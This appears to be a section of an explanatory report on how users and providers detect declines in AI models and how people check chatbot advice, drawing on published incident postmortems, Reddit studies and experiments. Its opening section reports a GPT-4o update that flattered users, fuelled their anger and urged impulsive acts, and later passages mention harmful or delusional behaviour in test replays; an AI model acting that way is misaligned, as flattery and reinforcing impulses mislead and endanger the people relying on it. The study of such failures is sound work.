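Providers announce few of the changes that affect safety, so users usually have to notice a decline from the replies alone, and sometimes they do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three incidents in which their assistants got worse, including who noticed, what revealed the problem and how long it took to fix.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

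OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that failed to catch a flattering GPT-4o update before its release. Automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so the only evidence against the good results was the testers' vague unease, and it released the update.

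OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

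The public objected within days to an update that test users had liked. One possible reason for the difference is that a person who is told their business plan is brilliant may simply agree. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the update went viral on social media after its release. Anyone who saw the same praise for other people's plans had a reason to doubt the praise for their own.

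### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic took a month to repair a less noticeable fault. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 5 August 2025 the company began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model by mistake to servers set up for very long texts, and these requests got worse replies. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

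The complaints were confusing, partly because if one message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually did too, so some people got a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong. Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, which anyone could spot. The other sometimes stopped a model from choosing the most probable next word, and the resulting reply might just look badly written.

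Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and became more frequent. Examples from users then helped it isolate the causes.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

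The third incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. In early March, the company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, because long waits made the program look frozen. Later that month, a change meant to save costs introduced a bug. If someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude kept discarding its earlier reasoning and lost track of why it was doing things. In April, the company instructed Claude to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

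Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems through staff use or tests. Several weeks of testing had also shown no harm from the April instruction. The company later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic explained the first change to users in a message inside the program. It later added reminders that they could choose more reasoning, but most kept the lower setting.

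The table shows how long six of the changes lasted.

| Change | What users could notice | Introduced | Main fix | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | Excessive praise and agreement | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude: wrong servers | Worse replies for some people | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: corrupted text | Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
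| Claude Code: less reasoning | Less intelligent work | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: shorter replies | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Flattery and stray Thai characters disappeared faster than a general loss of quality, but the time each problem lasted depended on more than how quickly users noticed it. Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the instruction about shorter replies. It had also reduced the reasoning on purpose, so it had to reverse that decision as well as find the cause.

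Claude Code's users are also well placed to notice when it gets worse. They are mostly programmers, who can run the code and see within minutes whether it works. They can also post examples that engineers can reproduce, and Anthropic says people who did so enabled it to find and fix the problems. Even so, one fault lasted two weeks and another change lasted more than a month. A parent who asks about a fever has no similar test and would find it much harder to show that last month's answer was better.

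### What people remark on

Reddit posts show which changes people talk about. The best-studied case is August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* compared 668,063 posts about several companies' assistants from before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points. The theme of a perceived decline in performance grew most, by 9.3 points. Posts also expressed more disappointment after the publicity, more anger about removed features, more complaints of inconsistent behaviour and more calls to bring back the old version.

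Many of these complaints concerned warmth. Dai and colleagues found that 27.2% of posts on the forum r/ChatGPT in the week after the release expressed frustration with a version, objected to GPT-4o's removal or reported missing conversations. At least 30.5% of those posts involved emotional support or attachment, whereas an OpenAI study had found such uses in only about 2% of messages. People who have lost something they care about are probably more likely to post than people who were given an incorrect spreadsheet formula.

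Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found an even stronger emphasis on attachment in 150 posts from the first 48 hours. Of these, 87 expressed emotional attachment or dependency, and only six compared what the two models could do. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito searched for reactions to GPT-4o's removal, which favours posts about loss, and two days gave people little time to test the new model. Naito chose the short period because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without documenting the changes, so there would have been no way to know which version later posts described.

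People also comment on refusals and memory. *Large Language Lovers* found that in communities for people with AI companions, posts about model changes jumped immediately after GPT-5's release. Across the whole study, 89 threads were about refusals and safety limits, 72 about memory and continuity between chats, and 62 about changes in how a companion responded.

People who use an assistant for support seem to mention a decline in quality less often than people who treat it as a companion. Dai and colleagues found that 6.6% of posts about companionship also mentioned a recent decline, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy or emotional support and 3.0% of all posts. Someone who talks to a companion every day knows its manner well and may notice a small change. The posts can't show whether people seeking support had less to complain about or were unable to tell that the advice had got worse.

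Complaints about unsafe advice are much less prominent. None of the five themes that grew most after GPT-5, or after GPT-5.1 was released three months later, was about missing warnings. Posts about trust and invented facts rose by 3.0 points after GPT-5.1, so people do sometimes notice errors. Complaints about too much moderation rose slightly more, by 3.5 points. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classified user-reported problems with language models and put only 1.83% under declining performance and 5.55% under malfunctioning software.

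Users may complain about something other than what has become dangerous. In the test conversations from mid-August 2025 that Kirgis and colleagues analysed, GPT-5 showed far more harmful than helpful behaviour. A writer on Reddit complained of GPT-5's replies that "There's no soul in it anymore." The tests used simulated users and not the ordinary app, so the writer may never have encountered the dangerous behaviour. But a company that responded only to complaints about coldness would have had no reason to look for that behaviour, and might have made it worse.

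### How people recognise sycophancy

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined how people on r/ChatGPT recognise flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. The easiest cue to spot was stock praise, such as an answer that opened by calling the question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others relied on what they already knew. One start-up founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some people compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other assistants, and some noticed that it contradicted itself when they rephrased a question.

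Stock praise is easy to look for, but a polite reply that never challenges a bad plan may not contain any. The other methods take knowledge or effort. Some users also don't object to sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies.

Memories of earlier versions can also be unreliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April and became too agreeable in versions released after May. But OpenAI released its notoriously flattering version in April and withdrew it the same month. The user may have meant a different April version, but people who haven't kept old replies can't check what they remember.

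Watching for a change in style would not reveal every kind of decline. Şenol tested whether automatic measures could detect the falling accuracy in the 100-turn dialogues early, and none did so reliably. Because the replies stayed coherent, a monitor that checked for erratic answers would have missed the problem, and a person probably would have missed it too.

### False alarms

People also perceive a decline when an assistant hasn't changed. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice of a fault that had lasted 56.5 hours. He considered the admission notable because complaints about declining quality often prove unfounded.

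The best evidence of false alarms comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and, before seeing the models' names, vote for one answer, declare a tie or choose "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only models whose published versions stayed fixed, so changes in the votes were unlikely to come from new versions.

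Voters still became harsher. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Harder questions or a new layout probably did not cause the rise, because it also appeared for easy questions in English and during periods when the website did not change. The pool of voters had changed, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the same voters became harsher over time. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. Seeing a strong model in one round did not make people stricter in the next, which suggests that their standards rose gradually as AI in general improved.

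A company tracking 18 of these models separately would have concluded that 17 had got worse. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models removed most of this apparent decline, cutting the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A person who uses only one assistant has no unchanged model to compare it with.

The study's records did not include the questions themselves, so they can't fully rule out a shift towards harder ones. A server setting could also have changed even though the model had not. Voters may have been reading more carefully rather than expecting more, in which case some of the faults they found were real and had been there all along. Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing models, so other people's standards may rise more slowly.

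Hiding the models' names can help show whether users are noticing a real difference or reacting to a new label. During the backlash against GPT-5, someone built a website that showed people pairs of unlabelled replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o and asked which they preferred. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the results people posted were split. People chose whether to share their results, so this was not a controlled study. The test also compared single replies, so it couldn't show whether a model remembers someone or still feels familiar after months of use.

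It is hard to prove that users were wrong to think an AI tool had got worse, because an investigation that finds no major cause can still miss a real one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, investigated complaints about it. They found no conclusive large fault, only smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour. Some of these shifts came from new features. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, published later by the user johnzfitch, describes a further fault that had been in the program since 1 October 2025, a month before Tibo's report. The user reported it in January 2026 and links to a fix. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

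### How many answers one person needs

Suppose an assistant's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A careful user counts the answers they consider wrong before and after the change. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, and at most a 5% chance of raising the alarm if nothing has changed. The number of answers they need from each period is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

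Here *p* is the share of answers the user marks as wrong before the change, *q* is the share afterwards, and 7.85 reflects the two chances the user has chosen. If they recognise every error and never doubt a right answer, then *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.10:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Now suppose the user judges answers about as well as the participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study, who doubted 77.4% of wrong answers and 24.8% of right ones. The shares they doubt are:

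before: 0.05 × 0.774 + 0.95 × 0.248 = 27.4%

after: 0.10 × 0.774 + 0.90 × 0.248 = 30.1%

The error rate has risen by 5 percentage points, but the share of answers the user doubts has risen by only 2.6 points, and most of the answers they doubt are correct in both periods. To notice the change from their doubts, the user now needs about 4,600 answers from each period. At ten questions a day, that takes 15 months before the change and another 15 after it.

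The next table repeats the calculation for the fault that affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. It assumes the fault ruined every reply it affected, which makes the fault seem easier to detect than it was. The last column uses the rates from the experiment with GPT-3's medical answers, in which people doubted 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones.

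| Rise in the error rate | User who recognises every error | User with the rates above | User facing errors like GPT-3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% to 5.8% (fault ruins 0.8% of replies) | 13,800 | 196,000 | 2.2 million |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 4,600 | 52,000 |
| 5% to 20% (fault ruins 16% of replies) | 70 | 530 | 6,000 |

A programmer who tests 20 replies a day could collect 70 in less than four days. No single user could detect the smallest rise without asking thousands of questions, even with perfect judgement. This fits Anthropic's experience that the early complaints looked like normal variation.

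Real users would find a decline even harder to notice, because they don't keep count of bad answers and their questions change from month to month. Their standards may also change. If a user's doubts grew as fast as rejections did on Chatbot Arena, an unchanged assistant would seem to have doubled its error rate in about a month and a half. This comparison is loose, because an Arena voter has to reject two answers at once.

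A person can sometimes notice a change much sooner, from only two answers. They might ask the same question again and find that the instruction to call 111 has disappeared. They would have to remember the first answer or look it up, and one missing warning could be chance rather than a lasting change, but it would be enough to make them check.

### Why pooled reports do better

Many users together can collect enough answers quickly. If 1,000 people each judged ten answers a day, they would make 10,000 judgements daily, more than twice the 4,600 needed. Most people don't report their doubts. If they reported only one doubted answer in 100, a comparison would need about 650,000 answers from each period, but a service with a million users, each getting ten answers a day, would supply that many in less than two hours.

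Pooling complaints also lets people who know a subject protect those who don't. If an update made an assistant's advice about fevers worse, most parents might not notice, but a nurse who used it could recognise the error. One clear example from the nurse could be more useful than thousands of vague complaints, because the company can put the same question to the old and new versions.

Yet Anthropic took weeks to find its faults despite having many users, so a shortage of answers can't have been the main obstacle. The number of complaints also changes for reasons unrelated to answer quality, and collecting more complaints does not solve this. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* found a rise of 6.8 points in posts about declining performance in the weeks after Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in August 2025. Some of these posts referred to a fault that Anthropic had acknowledged,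 but the company had also introduced unpopular weekly limits on use.

Some users had expected a decline from the start. When Claude 4.1 came out, one advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic would "quietly make it worse". Such constant suspicion makes complaints less informative, because people complain whether or not anything has changed. But suspicious users can be right. Another user insisted that the problem had continued after Anthropic declared it fixed, and the company later confirmed that related faults lasted into September.

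A more serious weakness of counting complaints is that people may like a change that makes advice worse. OpenAI's A/B test combined the reactions of a small number of users, who seemed to like the sycophantic version. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI concluded that this probably amplified the problem, because people tend to rate agreement highly. More such ratings would only have made the company more confident in the wrong version.

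Users may also have missed a change for the worse when GPT-4o first launched in May 2024. In Moore and colleagues' replayed conversations, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. On Reddit, the theme that grew most after the launch was disappointment that the voice and video features OpenAI had demonstrated were not yet available. None of the five fastest-growing themes concerned excessive agreement. However, the version in the replays may have differed from the one at launch, so users may have had less to notice.

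The fever reply could get worse in the same way. If an update removed the exception for babies under three months, the reply would be shorter and more reassuring. Most parents would like it at least as much as before, and most of their babies would recover, so complaints might even fall.

Researchers can sometimes detect a change that users welcome by tracking what people talk about instead of counting complaints. Dai and colleagues found that posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to increase soon after GPT-4o's launch. They replayed three years of posts in order to see when a monitoring system would have raised an alarm. The earliest alarm about therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update. The system raised no alarm when its categories were based only on posts from before late March 2023, so the result depended on how well it recognised the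 subject. OpenAI could have learned from an alarm that more people were discussing ChatGPT as a source of emotional support, but it would still have had to examine ChatGPT's replies to find out whether they were safe.

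## What helps people check advice?

Users can seldom tell from the replies alone that an assistant has got worse, so they need other ways to check its advice. Most say they already check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. Respondents most often reported searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and looking at what other people had written. Records of behaviour show that many people check less than the survey suggests and rarely open the chatbot's sources.

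### What people do unprompted

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. Many of the searches were probably trivial, such as checking how long a film lasts, and gave people little reason to open a source.

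In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates more reason to check references by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. These rates are imprecise because the sample was so small.

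*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how people check a chatbot's answers. In the experiment, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong about three of them, while a browser extension logged the pages they opened. For every question, 82 people visited at least one ordinary website, while 63 people never visited one. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened, so they did nearly all their checking through their own searches. A search button below each answer made this easy. Most people invited to take part dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so these rates may not apply to the public.

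Whether people checked the advice depended much more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots less opened other sources more often, but people were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Consulting a professional is a stronger check, but it costs more. In a KFF poll from early 2026, cited in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to skip this step. Some of these people probably had minor questions that needed no doctor, but others had little choice. In a survey by West Health, an American health policy organisation, 14% of recent users of AI for health said they had turned to it because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because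 they couldn't reach a doctor or other provider.

Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through online support groups in Saudi Arabia. About 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they had found elsewhere.

### A chatty manner and a button to click

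In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a reason why people might not check advice and a tool that might get them to. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which was more conversational with some of them than with others. Each participant sent it one question from a list, received false information, and then rated the assistant's credibility.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

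Liao and Sundar explain the result with the *negative machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions as people can. They argue that a stiff reply reminds readers that they are dealing with a machine, so they are more likely to make this assumption, and to trust the advice less, than if the reply were chatty. Their earlier conference abstract attributed the higher trust in chatty replies to a different shortcut, the sense of dealing with another social being, so the effect of style is better established than the reason for it.

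Even when the negative machine heuristic is active, it protects people only crudely against bad advice. An adviser's ability to detect emotions has no bearing on whether ginger cures cancer, and someone who discounts everything a machine tells them will also discount its correct advice.

Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect with a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. When it was right, the estimated effect was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

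Liao and Sundar also varied the help participants got with checking. One group got none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and nearly half did. A fourth group had to click it before continuing. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

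People who chose to click may have been suspicious already, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. The compulsory button is a fairer test because trusting people had to click it too. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and we can't tell whether the button would also have made people doubt a correct answer.

### Better judgement or more doubt

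An aid can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept either by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones or by making them doubt every answer. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The table compares a reader with no aid to readers using two different aids. The last column shows sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

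| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No aid | 72 | 14 | 78 | 0.8 |
| Aid that makes people more suspicious | 56 | 8 | 68 | 0.8 |
| Aid that improves judgement | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.5 |

Both aids reduce the number of wrong answers accepted from 14 to 8, so they would look equally good in an experiment that used only wrong answers. But the suspicious reader also rejects 16 more right answers than someone with no aid, and makes fewer correct judgements overall.

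The suspicious reader avoids six wrong answers but also rejects 16 right ones, so suspicion reduces harm overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 / 6). A parent may prevent serious harm by rejecting false reassurance about a young baby's fever, but could cause it by rejecting a correct instruction to call 111.

In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) call for ways to reduce overreliance on AI without pushing people to reject it altogether.

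### Confidence labels

People want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered this important for health advice and 58% for advice on relationships and family.

Warren and colleagues then tested labels on 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Some screenshots had a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", some had icons for sources, and some had neither.

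On a five-point scale, people who saw a confidence label rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. Their ratings for answers labelled high-confidence and low-confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the labels could only change how much people trusted the answers overall. They lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Accurate labels would help more, but their accuracy depends on how well the assistant can detect its own mistakes. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap in ratings would have roughly doubled, to about 0.3 points, assuming the two effects add up.

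Participants were also warier of medical answers in general, rating their accuracy 3.60, compared with about 3.74 for the other topics. They were not significantly better at spotting the wrong dose than the wrong advice about the plant. Both the right and the wrong answer about labetalol included advice to consult a healthcare professional, so this advice could not help anyone tell them apart.

Learning the correct answer had a much larger effect. Trust in the chatbot then fell by 1.42 points among people who had seen a wrong answer with a sign of confidence and rose by 0.45 points among those who had seen a right one.

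Interviews with eight AI users suggest that people also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that," even though the label was meant to show users when to check.

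Highlighting uncertain parts of an answer can reduce overreliance, but it can also make people more likely to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study that found both effects.

### Sources and disclaimers

A source can improve people's judgement if they open it, but it can also make them feel that they don't need to open it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers about the 2024 European elections (*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*). They varied the topic, the sources cited, whether the answer was true and whether it had a disclaimer, then asked people about checking it.

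Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to check the answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People were more inclined to check when they already doubted the answer, and its content mattered more than the disclaimer or the sources. People made this choice in a survey about politics, so the results may not predict what a worried parent would do. But Denecke and Gabarron similarly found that disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people wanted a second opinion on medical advice.

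It is reasonable to trust an answer more because it cites a reputable source if that source supports the answer, but readers have to read the source to know whether it does. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models told to cite their sources gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers about news, but the models that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate.

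In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, the links to data analysis helped people judge both correct and incorrect claims, so they seem to have improved judgement and not just made people more suspicious. However, the two results come from separate experiments, one with a chatbot that was always right and one with a chatbot that sometimes made mistakes.

Medical advice can come with too many sources to check. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the citations in answers to English-language questions about mental health from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries. The median was between 10 and 12 for all three. Answers about medication averaged 44 citations, though a few answers with very long lists, mostly from ChatGPT, raised the averages. At two minutes a page, reading 11 sources takes 22 minutes and reading 44 takes almost an hour and a half.

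Several people interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted the chatbot to show the relevant passage from each source. That would help the parent of the ten-week-old baby, who needs one sentence from the NHS guide. But the chatbot would choose the passage, and if it had missed the rule for young babies, it might quote the general advice instead.

### Knowing how chatbots fail

Yazan and colleagues gave each person three right and three wrong answers, so their results can distinguish better judgement from a general suspicion of the answers. The table shows how the odds of choosing the correct answer changed with three traits. Each figure compares people one standard deviation apart on a trait, which is a typical difference between people. A figure above 1 means that those who scored higher on the trait had better odds.

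| Trait | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower trust in chatbots | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 2.48 |
| Greater knowledge of chatbots | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.51 |

People who trusted the chatbot less did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right, as we would expect if they were more suspicious of its answers. The same was true when people believed a question was too hard for the chatbot. Overall, this belief reduced the number of questions they answered correctly, so they were poor judges of which questions are hard for a chatbot.

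The effect of knowing about chatbots is closer to better judgement, because this knowledge helped people when answers were wrong and didn't clearly hurt them when answers were right. It didn't make people check more often, but Yazan and colleagues suggest it helped them assess what they found.

This result is encouraging for AI literacy training but does not test it. The researchers measured knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "prompt" and "hallucination". People who know these terms may also be better at searching, and teaching someone the word "hallucination" may not help them recognise when an AI has made something up. A test of training would have to randomly assign some people to a course, then show everyone both right and wrong answers. The benefit was also too small to be statistically significant when the researchers analysed all six questions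 together.

### Asking again and thinking first

Another easy check is to ask an assistant the same question twice, in separate chats. This can improve judgement if wrong answers change more often than right ones. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and a second attempt contradicts half of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, second attempts would contradict 5 of the 10 wrong ones and 4.5 of the 90 right ones. A contradicted answer would then have a 53% chance of being wrong (5 / 9.5), compared with 10% for answers in general.

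The other five wrong answers would pass the check, and users might trust them more as a result. Asking again within the same long chat is a weaker test, because Şenol found that repeated replies became more alike as accuracy fell.

Checking advice with a second AI assistant could help, because it may make different mistakes. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right, while visits to ordinary websites made no difference. But people did no better on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. The higher scores may therefore reflect the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion rather than the effect of the opinion itself.

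Whether people search before or after seeing the chatbot's answer may also matter. Everyone in that experiment saw the answer before they could search, and the researchers suspect that it shaped what people looked for and accepted. A parent who reads about teething in a chatbot's answer may search for "teething fever" and find pages that seem to confirm the answer.

Thinking or searching first would avoid this, and would give people their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film-trivia experiments, people with access to the AI seem to have given up many correct answers they would have reached alone, so forming an answer first could help. Thinking first is least useful to someone with no idea of the answer. For example, a parent who has never heard of the rule for young babies won't discover it by thinking about it.

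### Checking whether the assistant has changed

Users can't tell from any of these methods whether an assistant is worse than it was last month. Release notes could show this, but Abraham and Bucknall found the changes that mattered for safety flagged in only two of eight public change logs.

The wording of a notice affects whether it improves judgement. "We have updated our model" gives a parent no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so it can only make them warier of every answer. If the notice said that answers are now shorter and may leave out exceptions, parents would know what to look for, but only if they read it and knew that age could be an exception.

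Independent monitors can put a fixed set of questions to an assistant at regular intervals, which a single user can't do. Using the same questions each time makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose a monitor asks 1,000 health questions before and after an update, and the number of wrong answers rises from 50 to 80 because 40 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. If the update had made no overall difference, those 50 changes should have split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The count of 40 is more than four standard deviations above the expected 25. If the monitor had used a different set of 1,000 questions each time, the same rise would be only about 2.7 standard deviations.

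The monitor would need to use the same app as the public and ask each question several times, because answers vary by chance. It would also have to keep some questions secret, or a company could train its assistant to answer them. The questions would need specific details, such as the baby's age, and the markers would need to notice what an answer leaves out.

A user can copy the method on a small scale by saving a few questions with known answers and asking them again every month. Five questions are too few to measure a general decline. If the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer would rise only from 23% to 41%. But asking the fever question again would show the parent whether the instruction to call 111 had disappeared.

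### Who should bear the cost

People can't realistically check everything a chatbot tells them. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of chatbot messages in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. At five minutes per check, someone who asked ten questions a day would spend 50 minutes checking the answers.

A check is worth making when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

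smallest harm worth checking for = cost of the check / (error rate × share of errors the check catches)

If a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and 5% of answers are wrong, people spend an average of 5 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 125 minutes checking for each error they catch. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse than losing about two hours, which is true for a young baby's fever but not for most recipes. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the figure would rise to 625 minutes. As assistants improve, people therefore have good reason to check less, and will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

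Providers can check advice once for many users, which is an argument for putting more of the burden on them. If 10,000 parents each spent five minutes checking the same advice about fever, they would spend more than 800 hours in total. A provider could instead have a paediatrician check the advice for each age group, and program the assistant to ask the child's age. Relying on users to check advice also gives the least protection to people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford or reach a doctor.

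Courts may push providers in this direction. Marai and colleagues describe a 2026 German ruling that held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI summaries. The court rejected the defence that users knew not to trust AI information blindly, and found that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable.

Liability for false statements would not cover omissions like the one in the fever reply. Providers also can't check everything, because the right advice may depend on something only the user knows.

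Strict liability for omissions could have a different drawback, because a provider could protect itself by telling every parent to call a doctor, whatever the child's age or symptoms. That would be the right instruction for the parent of the ten-week-old baby, but parents of otherwise healthy four-year-olds with mild fevers would get it too. Parents who often found the warning unnecessary might then ignore it when it mattered.
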